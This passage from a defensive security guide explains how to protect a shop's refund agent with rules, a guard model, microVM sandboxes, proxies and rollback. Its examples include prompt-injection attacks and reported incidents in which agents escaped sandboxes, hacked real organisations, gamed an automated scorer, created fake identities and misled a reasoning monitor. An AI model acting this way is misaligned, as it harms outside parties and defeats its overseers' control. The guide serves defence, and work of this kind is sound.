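Adding coded rules to the guidance made the defence worse. Ruan and colleagues think this happened because failures that would otherwise have led to more general guidance were turned into rules instead. When the defence used only rules, their number grew from none to 97 in five rounds. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the practice cases but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new cases, because the rules mostly fitted the specific attacks they came from. A rule such as "never refund more than the price" avoids this problem because it describes the harm itself, so it works however the attacker phrases the request.

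Automatic revision can also make an agent nearly useless. When GPT-5.5 wrote the changes, the success rate of the memory attacks fell to 20.3%, but the agent's average score on the users' own tasks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The shop should have a member of staff read each change, especially one that contains an exception, as well as rerunning its regression suite. In one of the paper's cases, the revised guidance allowed authorised administrators to carry out a security check, and the agent accepted the request's own wording as proof of authorisation.

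### What can mislead a guard

HARDE and auto mode differ in what the guard reads. HARDE's monitor reads the whole trajectory, so it can trace an action back to a line in a file, but an attacker may have written that line to influence the monitor too. Auto mode's guard never reads the file, so the file can't mislead it directly, but the guard can't always trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

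Both choices need changes to suit the refund agent. Auto mode treats the user's messages as the source of authority, but the refund agent's requests come from customers, who have no authority over the shop's money. The shop can give the guard a narrow question for each kind of call and take as many facts as possible from its own records.

| Proposed action | Question for the guard | What the guard reads |
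|---|---|---|
| Reply to a customer | Could this mislead her about money or deadlines? | The reply, the payment log, the delivery date and the refund rules |
| Refund above $50 | Does the claim describe damage to this item? | The customer's email and the order record |
| Report script | Does this do anything besides write the report? | The script and a description of the report |

A guard that can see the delivery date has a reasonable chance of noticing that "a week or two" would take the customer past her deadline. To judge the refund, the guard has to read text that may be hostile. The shop can limit the damage by checking the coded rules first and never letting the guard overrule them. A misled guard could then approve a refund that the customer doesn't deserve, but not one above the price or to another card.

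A guard that compares actions with the user's request also fails when the harmful instruction is in the request. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case, because the instruction would look to a guard like the user's own request.

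The guard may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In HARDE's main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both agent and monitor, and in auto mode a Claude model checks Claude models. The HARDE results show that a model can catch many of its own errors when given the separate job of finding them. They don't show whether a different model of equal ability would catch more, since the only alternative tested, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker. If the agent and guard tend to misread the same emails, a general test will underestimate how many of the agent's real errors the guard misses. The shop should measure the guard on failures from the shop's own agent, starting with April's red-team results.

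An agent can cause harm without making a suspicious tool call. Some attacks in Agent-SafetyBench, the third benchmark in the HARDE paper, make the agent give the user false information. Liu and colleagues found that checking actions may not detect these attacks, and that cleaning up tool results and adjusting the agent's prompt helped more. The refund shop's guard can catch a false promise only if the shop treats each outgoing reply as an action.

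A guard also adds delay and cost to each call it checks. If each check takes two seconds, five checks add ten seconds. No customer will notice that delay in a refund email, but it would annoy someone in a live chat. Auto mode saves time by not checking low-risk calls and by reasoning only about calls that fail a quick first check.

The program needs a setting for what happens when the guard is slow or unavailable. Calls that issue refunds or send data out should wait for the guard. Anyone who lets calls through during an outage, or switches safeguards off for a test, has no guard during that time. Safeguards were off for a test in the runs where Anthropic's models reached the open internet by mistake.

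## Building a sandbox for the agent's actions

A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, and these limits are the same whether the agent made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or set out to do harm. The sandbox therefore doesn't have to infer the purpose of an action, as a guard model does, sometimes incorrectly.

Of the refund agent's four tools, `run_code` needs a sandbox most, because a script can attempt almost anything. Each of the other three makes one fixed kind of request to a service the agent has to reach anyway.

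### The four boundaries

The file boundary determines which files the agent's code can read, change or delete. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The software has to follow any symbolic links (files that only point to other files) before it checks a file's path, because a link inside a shared folder can lead out of it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, usually enforces the file boundary. If the code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, the host computer enforces the boundary by attaching only the chosen folders.

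The process boundary keeps the code from seeing or controlling other running programs. It also restricts system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) and caps memory and processor time. The kernel or the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, enforces these limits. They are useful even without an attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in a training sandbox ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the stored output grew to tens of gigabytes.

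The network boundary limits which computers the code can contact. A firewall or a proxy (a program that makes connections on another program's behalf) enforces this limit from outside the sandbox. The credential boundary keeps passwords and keys out of every file and setting the code can read. A component outside the sandbox holds them and adds them to permitted requests.

None of these boundaries holds if the agent can change whatever enforces it. An agent with administrator rights on a machine can disable that machine's firewall, and Huang and colleagues saw agents try to get round checks by overwriting `/bin/bash`, the program that ran their commands. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the agent has already taken over its virtual machine, including the kernel. It puts the supervisor, which checks requests, holds credentials and writes the log, in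 a second virtual machine, and the processor hardware separates the two machines from each other and from the host. In the prototype, file access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more.

### From a restricted process to a full virtual machine

The lightest method runs the agent's code as an ordinary program under extra rules enforced by the host's kernel. On Linux, Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp restricts system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two without needing administrator rights. Its design assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaw.

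A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and networks, but shares the host's kernel with every other container on the machine. Moore and Zenla (2025), who build a competing product, find in *Goldilocks Isolation* that escapes from containers usually involve a kernel exploit. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measures how much memory such containers take when agents use them.

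gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, which intercepts the container's system calls and filters its access to the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that this adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. The model itself takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so nobody would notice.

A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own small kernel and very few simulated devices. Malicious code must break out of the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built Firecracker, the best-known microVM, and *Firecracker* (2020) reports its memory overhead. A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer, so it can run Android or a graphical desktop. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) cites start-up times in seconds for full virtual machines.

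| Method | What separates the code from the host | Start-up | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Rules in the host's kernel | About 5 ms extra (Wang and Zheng) | No measurable loss of database speed |
| Container | A separate view of the system, but the same kernel | 381 ms for Docker (Moore and Zenla) | About 50 MB of memory when idle, 200 MB at peak |
| gVisor | A second kernel in front of the host's | About 200 ms (an estimate listed by Wang and Zheng) | Sequential file reads 20–40% slower |
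| MicroVM | Its own kernel and a small hypervisor layer | Under 125 ms for the boot alone (AWS) | About 3 MB of overhead in 2020 |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel and a larger hypervisor layer | Seconds | About 131 MB of overhead in 2020, with the program QEMU |

The start-up column can't be used to rank the methods, because AWS timed only the boot of a minimal kernel, while the Docker figure covers the start of a whole container. *Nanvix* (2026) compares three of them more fairly. It replayed a record of real cloud requests on one server and started a new sandbox for each request. The server sustained 4,310 requests a second with plain processes, 43 with Firecracker and about 9 with gVisor. The load appears to have risen in large steps, so these rates are rough, but they contradict the common assumption that gVisor always has less overhead than a microVM.

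When running sandboxes in bulk, it also matters how many fit on one machine. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per machine. DeepSeek also places its containers inside virtual machines as a further barrier, so they are better protected than the word "container" suggests.

A microVM isolates an agent more strongly than a container does because the agent's code can't reach the host's kernel directly. It is less settled whether a microVM is also stronger than a strict set of kernel rules, such as Apple's Seatbelt. *SideKernel* (2026) says the answer depends on the assumed attacker and leaves the question open. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers shares a machine, although this means giving up the argument for their own system in that setting.

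For a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, a sandbox that starts in 5 milliseconds instead of 381 makes a noticeable difference. The refund agent writes only one report a week. Even if each sandbox took two seconds to start, the shop would wait less than two minutes a year, so it may as well use a microVM.

### How Anthropic contains three products

Anthropic isolates its three main agent products differently, largely because of who uses them. On claude.ai, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files disappear after the session. Claude Code works on a developer's machine, where kernel rules let it read files but write only inside the project folder, and block the network by default. Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so Anthropic put that agent in a full virtual machine instead of relying on users to approve each command.

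The sandbox in Claude Code produced the 84% drop in permission prompts, because the program does not need to ask before running a command whose effects the kernel confines. Fewer interruptions make the tool much more convenient, but the figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevents. Claude Code can read files outside the project by default, so its protection against leaks depends heavily on the network block.

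Claude Code can also run commands without the sandbox's restrictions. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply them to each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can exempt a command. Cowork's first version had no such process, because the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine. This was safer in principle, but if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why.

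Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved out the local tool servers, which give the agent extra tools, partly because some need to work with databases and other software on the user's computer. An agent described as running in a virtual machine may run only partly inside it, so buyers should ask which parts do.

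Isolation also makes monitoring harder. Security teams found that their monitoring software could detect a running virtual machine but not what happened inside it, and Anthropic did not yet have a good solution. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, though Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Across the three products, the standard parts (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) proved dependable, but a network proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. A small company should therefore buy or reuse the isolation layer and focus its testing on the code it has to write around it.

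### The proxy and its allowlist

An egress proxy checks each outgoing connection against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a design in which the agent's microVM has no network card at all. A connection to a listed host goes through four steps:

1. The script asks for a host by name over a private channel to the proxy, its only route out.
2. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist and looks up its address. It refuses internal addresses, including those where cloud servers hand out credentials.
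3. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, allows or refuses the connection and signs a record of the decision.
4. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked. For encrypted traffic, it also confirms that the server name in the opening message matches the host the script asked for.

If the host isn't on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The proxy looks up the host's IP address only after approval, because the lookup itself can leak data. For example, if a script looks up `jane-smith-12-mill-lane.example.com`, the query goes to a server run by the owner of example.com, who then knows where Jane Smith lives. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through lookups of this kind.

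Adding a service to an allowlist also makes all of its functions available to the agent, and for this reason Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of capabilities. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's key for that service could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The allowlist didn't block this because every connection went to a permitted address.

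Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests using the attacker's key are blocked. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other. This placement is a compromise, since code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

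An agent can also reach other systems through a listed service's own connections. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) makes this point about package proxies, internal servers that download software libraries for other machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July got out of their sandbox through one. If the shop let the refund agent's script use a package proxy and the script took over the proxy, it could reach everything the proxy can.

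GitLab recommends blocking functions that ordinary downloads never use, such as administration and token renewal. It also recommends limiting the proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves, and setting alerts for long connections or bulk outbound transfers. More generally, it advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet.

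Sandlock can permit one kind of web request to one path on a host, such as downloads from a single folder, instead of allowing all traffic to that host. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it, so the sandboxed program must trust a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Even then, a script can hide data in the address of a page it requests. The refund agent's report needs only the week's orders, which the program around the agent can supply as a file, so an empty allowlist is best for its script.

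### Keys the agent can use but not read

Some agents need to call services that require a key. Tracekit Box gives the sandboxed code a placeholder, a random string in place of the real key. When the code sends a request to the right host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in one header, a labelled line at the top of the request. The proxy blocks both the placeholder and the key in any other traffic it can read. It also removes the key from replies, in case the service repeats it.

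Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed, including one in which the code put the secret in the wrong header. This is a first version tested by its own developer, so the results are better evidence that the design can work than that it withstands a determined attacker. Cowork applies the same principle more simply, by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and giving the virtual machine a session token with fewer rights. This token can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

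An agent can still misuse a key that it can't read. If a database key allows both reading and deleting, a script can delete every order through a proxy that adds the key. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees, and Ghosh's proxy doesn't assess what the code sends to a permitted host. The key therefore has to grant only the permissions the task needs. For the refund agent's order lookups, that means a database account that can only read orders.

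### What can be undone

A sandbox can also delay an action's effects until somebody has checked them. In Sandlock, a script uses its working folder as normal, but the system stores its changes separately. When the script ends, the program around it can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run shows what would change without applying it. Tracekit Box returns changes as a list of edits, checks every file before writing any, and requires explicit consent for files that control later automation.

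A sandbox can save a snapshot of its state before a command runs and restore it if something goes wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that runs harmless commands directly, blocks destructive ones and takes a snapshot before running any others. If a command returns an error, the system restores the snapshot. But a script that fills the weekly report with wrong figures usually returns no error, so its changes would stay. The shop should therefore check the result, for instance by comparing the report's total with the payment log.

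A snapshot helps only if it covers everything that changed. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that saved edits to source files leave out installed packages, database contents and running services. *DeltaBox* (2026) adds that undoing file edits without restoring the running programs leaves the two inconsistent. A complete rollback therefore needs snapshots of both. *DeltaBox* lists 10 to 100 milliseconds for a snapshot of the file system and 0.2 to 2 seconds for one of a Firecracker machine, which saves the running programs but not the files.

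Restoring a snapshot can even cause harm if an earlier action had effects outside the sandbox. Suppose the agent pays a $38 refund, crashes and restarts from a snapshot taken before the payment. It has no record of the refund, so it pays again. DeepSeek's earlier training system avoided this kind of repetition by logging each completed command and reusing the recorded result during recovery. The refund agent's payment log should likewise be stored where a rollback can't change it.

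Once a rollback can no longer undo an effect, the shop can only take a compensating action, a new step that makes up for some of the damage.

| Effect | Can the shop undo it? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A report written in the sandbox | Yes | Discard the file |
| A note added to an order | Yes, if the database keeps old versions | Restore the old version |
| A refund waiting in a queue | Yes | Cancel it |
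| A refund already paid | No | Ask the customer to return the money |
| An email already sent | No | Send a correction |
| An address sent to a stranger | No | Warn the customer and close the leak |

The third row suggests an inexpensive precaution. If the shop holds outgoing emails for 15 minutes and pays refunds in one batch each evening, it has time to cancel a mistake before it becomes permanent. Sandlock can't yet reverse web requests, so Wang and Zheng similarly propose holding them until the program approves that stage of the work. This wouldn't suit requests such as an order lookup, where the agent needs the reply before it can continue.

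### The refund agent's sandbox

In its first version, `run_code` worked on a company server with open internet access. The replacement needs very little.

| Boundary | Setting for `run_code` | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One read-only file of the week's refunds and one empty folder for the report | The host, which attaches nothing else |
| Processes | A new microVM for each report, with one processor, 1 GB of memory, 10 MB of output and five minutes to finish | The hypervisor and the host |
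| Network | No network card and no allowlist | The host |
| Credentials | None | The host, which puts no keys in the microVM |

Ordinary code prepares the input file, which contains order numbers, items, amounts and refund reasons chosen from a fixed list. The file leaves out names, addresses and gift notes, so the script can't leak them and a hostile gift note can't influence the report. The microVM's disk image already contains the libraries the script needs, so the script doesn't need to download anything.

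The report should be plain text. If it were a web page, an injected image link could send data to an outside server when a staff member opened the page on an office computer. The host destroys the microVM after each run and keeps the script, the input and the output in a log that the agent can't change.

The other three tools run outside the microVM, so their safety depends on the permissions of the accounts they use. `read_email` can access only the customer-service inbox. `look_up_order` uses the read-only database account. `issue_refund` holds the payment key. The payment system restricts that key to refunds on existing orders and applies the $500 daily limit, in addition to the rules that check each call. None of these credentials appears in the model's context.

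Before May, the shop should try to break each boundary with a harmless script. One script looks for files other than its input file and the report folder, another tries to open a connection, and others try to look up a host name, search for keys and fill the disk. The shop also needs scripts that test permitted actions, which should succeed. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including both actions that should be blocked and actions that should succeed, and all ten gave the intended result. The shop should rerun its scripts after every change to the configuration.

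### A wrong refund through the permitted tool

Suppose the man with the undamaged kettle writes in, and the agent accepts his claim. It calls `issue_refund(order="4417", amount=38)`. The call goes to the payment service, which the agent is supposed to use, and the tool adds the correct key. The call opens no forbidden file and starts no program in the microVM. The shop loses $38 even though all four boundaries hold.

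A tighter sandbox wouldn't help. The shop could cut off the payment service, but then the woman whose lid really is cracked wouldn't get her refund, because it uses the same tool, destination and key. The two cases differ only in whether the customer is telling the truth, and file, process, network and credential settings can't test for that. The payment key's limit does cap such losses at $500 a day.

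## How sandboxes fail

The $38 refund for an undamaged kettle went through even though the sandbox was working as designed. A sandbox can also fail because someone misconfigured a boundary, the software enforcing it has a flaw, or a service the agent is allowed to use can access more than anyone intended.

| Kind of failure | How it could happen at the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | A developer adds a network card to the microVM while fixing a report and forgets to remove it | Test the boundary before every run |
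| Flaw in the isolating software | A script breaks out through a bug in the hypervisor | Install patches quickly and put another barrier behind the first |
| Allowed service with too much reach | Scripts download libraries through an internal server that is connected to the internet | Remove the service, or restrict its own connections |
| Harm through a permitted channel | The agent pays a customer who lied | Limit or check the action itself |

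All four kinds of failure occurred in 2026, mostly during tests of how well models can attack computer systems. Testers switch off other safeguards in these tests to measure a model's full ability, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

### Internet access left on by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the environments. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet.

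The network boundary was missing. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses with its released models were also off, although the models had been through their usual safety training. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

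Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the review's first search had left out. Some of this partner's environments had therefore been open to the internet about six months before anybody noticed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It now asks partners to block internet access by default and to verify the block before each evaluation. For its own evaluations, it built a classifier that stops a run when the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

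### Flaws in the isolating software

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether models can escape containers in which researchers have deliberately left known weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reported the benchmark's original results in March. The best models reliably escaped misconfigured containers but solved none of the hardest tasks, which involved flaws in the kernel or the container software.

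Those models were from 2025, and the result was out of date within about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It was allowed 40 times as many tokens as the earlier models, so its greater ability may not explain the whole improvement. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox stopped responding, which would probably alert somebody in real use. Mythos Preview is older than the strongest models of late 2026.

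The benchmark is weaker evidence about a well-maintained system, because every container had a planted weakness and nobody was watching the agent. It also covers only containers. *AI Code Sandboxes*, a June 2026 comparison, notes that gVisor and Firecracker had no equivalent test with agents. The case for the shop's microVM therefore rests on its design and track record, as there is no published measurement of how well it resists current models. Marchand and colleagues' advice to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default is still sound.

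Models escaped the benchmark's containers in four ways that its designers had not planned, two of which relied on default login details. If specialists in sandbox escape leave such openings, a business should expect to leave some too.

Agents have also escaped through a kernel flaw outside a benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July incident, on July 19 agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. OpenAI then required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM, though the host still needs patching.

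Commercial sandboxes also have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found one in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, which developers use to run code in isolation. The sandbox connected only to permitted servers, but data could pass through one of them to a forbidden server. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. In mid-October, AIR said that Vercel was still working out how to fix it. Vercel had not responded to the reporter, so this account comes from AIR alone. Customers can't repair such a filter, but they can limit what a leak exposes by keeping secrets out of the sandbox.

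### A package server with a way out

The agents in OpenAI's July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws. Their containers had no direct internet access but could fetch software libraries from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

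Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through the package server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. These totals are approximate because some activity was missing from the data and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

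OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had asked them to attack another company.

The network boundary failed at the opening OpenAI had made for downloads. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package server. Agents didn't need a flaw in the server to exchange messages, because the permissions for installing packages also let them leave notes where other agents would find them.

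OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers for the test. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions used in OpenAI's products. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when it had the production prompt and ran in its usual program. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure, but it suggests that the agents in the test were far more likely to attack the sandbox than they would have been in ordinary use.

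People had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- On May 26 or thereabouts, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the package server, but those on call advised that the evaluation could continue.
- On July 5, after the server had failed, staff discovered that somebody had taken it over with administrator rights. They took it offline, closed the known flaw and brought a rebuilt server online on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day.
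- Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. It shut down the evaluation, removed the package server from that environment, and initially blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes there. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack.

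### Harm with the internet on by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without breaking any sandbox boundary. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

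Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

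The agents made no attempt to break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems, but nothing limited how they could use their internet connection. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. Its instructions also did not forbid deceiving real people. General security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and it requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

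The refund agent's email tool carries the same kind of risk because it can send messages to anyone, and a stronger microVM would not change that. Restricting replies to the email address on the order would prevent most of the harm.

### Operator error or a need for stronger isolation?

The Anthropic breaches are the clearest evidence that sandboxes can fail through operator error. The models used basic techniques on a connection that should not have existed, and Anthropic believes that sealing the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's mistakes were partly organisational. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

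But the failure of OpenAI's July 6 repair is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Staff had removed the shared password from new workloads and blocked the flaw they knew about, yet within two days agents were online again through a flaw nobody knew about. An operator can complete every item on a checklist and still fail to contain an agent that finds new flaws. The internal model wasn't especially large, either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack.

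Abdollahi and colleagues conclude from the incidents that determined agents can escape processes, containers and virtual machines. They therefore designed Airlock to preserve the evidence of what an agent did even if an attacker takes over the machine that supervises it. Stronger isolation of this kind addresses OpenAI's case, provided it also covers the services that agents share. It would have made no difference to Anthropic's or AISI's incidents if the connection had stayed open.

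Operator error has caused more of the harm so far than unknown flaws have, and it is easier to correct. But correct configuration is no longer enough for anyone running models that can find unknown flaws.

The models' own behaviour also contributed. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

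In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. But a 30% rate is far too high for an operator to rely on the model's restraint instead of a sealed network.

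### Checks an operator can run

Before each weekly report, the shop should rerun its harmless boundary tests inside the new microVM and cancel the report if any test script gets past the boundary. A configuration file is poor evidence that the boundary works, because it records what somebody intended.

Operators of more capable agents can have the model itself test the sandbox. Anthropic asks its partners to tell the model under test to study the sandbox's configuration, try to escape, and stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

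An agent that is told something false about its environment can treat real systems as if they were simulated. Before April's red-team test, the shop should itself check every statement the agent is given about the environment against the facts.

| What the agent is told | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|
| There is no internet access | A script tries to connect from inside |
| All the customers are invented | Staff compare the test addresses with the live customer list |
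| Refunds go to a test account | Staff pay one cent and see where it arrives |
| Every case can be settled within the rules | A member of staff settles it using only the agent's tools |

The last row matters because impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If a case can't be settled, the agent should hand it to staff.

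Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may mislead the agent.

**Allowed services need monitoring.** OpenAI's agents wrote their first file to the package server in April, about three months before the attack. An operator should list what each service normally does and set an alert for anything else, such as a new administrator account or an upload to a server meant for downloads. At the shop, the agent's account should never write to the order database, and the email service should never send to an address that isn't on an order.

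These alerts should come from the service's own records. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Operators should rehearse shutdown, because stopping an agent may leave behind accounts, keys and programs it created. On July 20, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 areas of the package server that agents had used for messages. On-call staff also need authority to act before they are certain. OpenAI now expects its on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

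The shop can hold a drill on a quiet afternoon. One person, without asking a manager, stops the agent, cancels its payment and email keys, freezes the evening's batch of refunds and saves the logs. A colleague then tries to issue a one-cent refund with the old key. If the refund goes through, the agent could have kept making payments.

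## Combining the four defences

By May the shop has trained its agent to ignore injected instructions, fixed the faults April's red team found, set up rules and a guard model to check tool calls, and moved its scripts into a microVM. How well these defences work together against a particular attack depends on which of them it must get past to cause the intended harm.

### One email with three demands

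A customer who bought a $38 kettle (order 4502) writes that its lid arrived cracked. His message also contains three instructions for the agent, written below his signature in white text on a white background. The instructions are to refund $380 to a new card, run a script that posts customers' records to a web address, and include the delivery address from order 4471 in the reply.

Training is the first defence. If it works, the agent ignores the white text, pays $38 and writes a polite answer. But in the SecPO tests, an attacker with 800 attempts still succeeded in 8.8% of tasks. If this email succeeds too, the agent proposes three harmful calls.

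| Demand | Rule check | Guard model | Sandbox | What happens if these all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $380 to a new card | Blocks it | Probably allows it | No effect | The payment system caps the loss at $500 a day |
| Post customers' records | Can't judge a whole program | Probably blocks it | Blocks the connection | The attacker gets every record the agent has looked up |
| Put another customer's address in the reply | Allows it | Allows it | No effect | A stranger knows where she lives |

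The rule check stops the refund because the amount exceeds the price and the card isn't the one used for the purchase. If a programming error disabled those two rules, the guard would be little help, because it checks whether a refund claim describes damage to the item, and this claim does.

The script has to get past both the guard and the sandbox to leak any records. Its input file contains no names, but the agent can copy into the script any record it has already looked up. The microVM has no network card, so the script can't send those records anywhere. If a developer had left a card in place and the guard had missed the script, the script could have sent the records out.

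Of the shop's four defences, only training can stop the third demand, which is for another customer's address. The rules allow the reply because it goes to the email address on the order, which is the attacker's own. The guard checks whether a reply misleads the customer about money or deadlines, but not whether it contains other people's addresses. The sandbox doesn't handle email.

April's red team could have found the gap, since its test searches outgoing email for planted addresses, but only if somebody had tried this attack. The fix is a rule that lets the agent look up an order only if the sender's address matches the one on the order. An attacker could get past that rule by forging another customer's address, but the reply would go to that customer.

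OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends this kind of tracing. The team follows each path from untrusted text to a serious effect and looks for an independent boundary that limits the effect. The guide calls the harm that remains possible after all controls the effective blast radius. For the refund agent, that is $500 a day plus any harm from what the agent can write to the person it is answering.

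### What three layers are worth

A layer is a defence that an attack has to get past. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of attacks, or one in a thousand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this product rule and says that everyone recommends layers but nobody quantifies how much protection each one adds.

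Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses 5 of the other 95 attacks in every hundred, or about 5.3% of them. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

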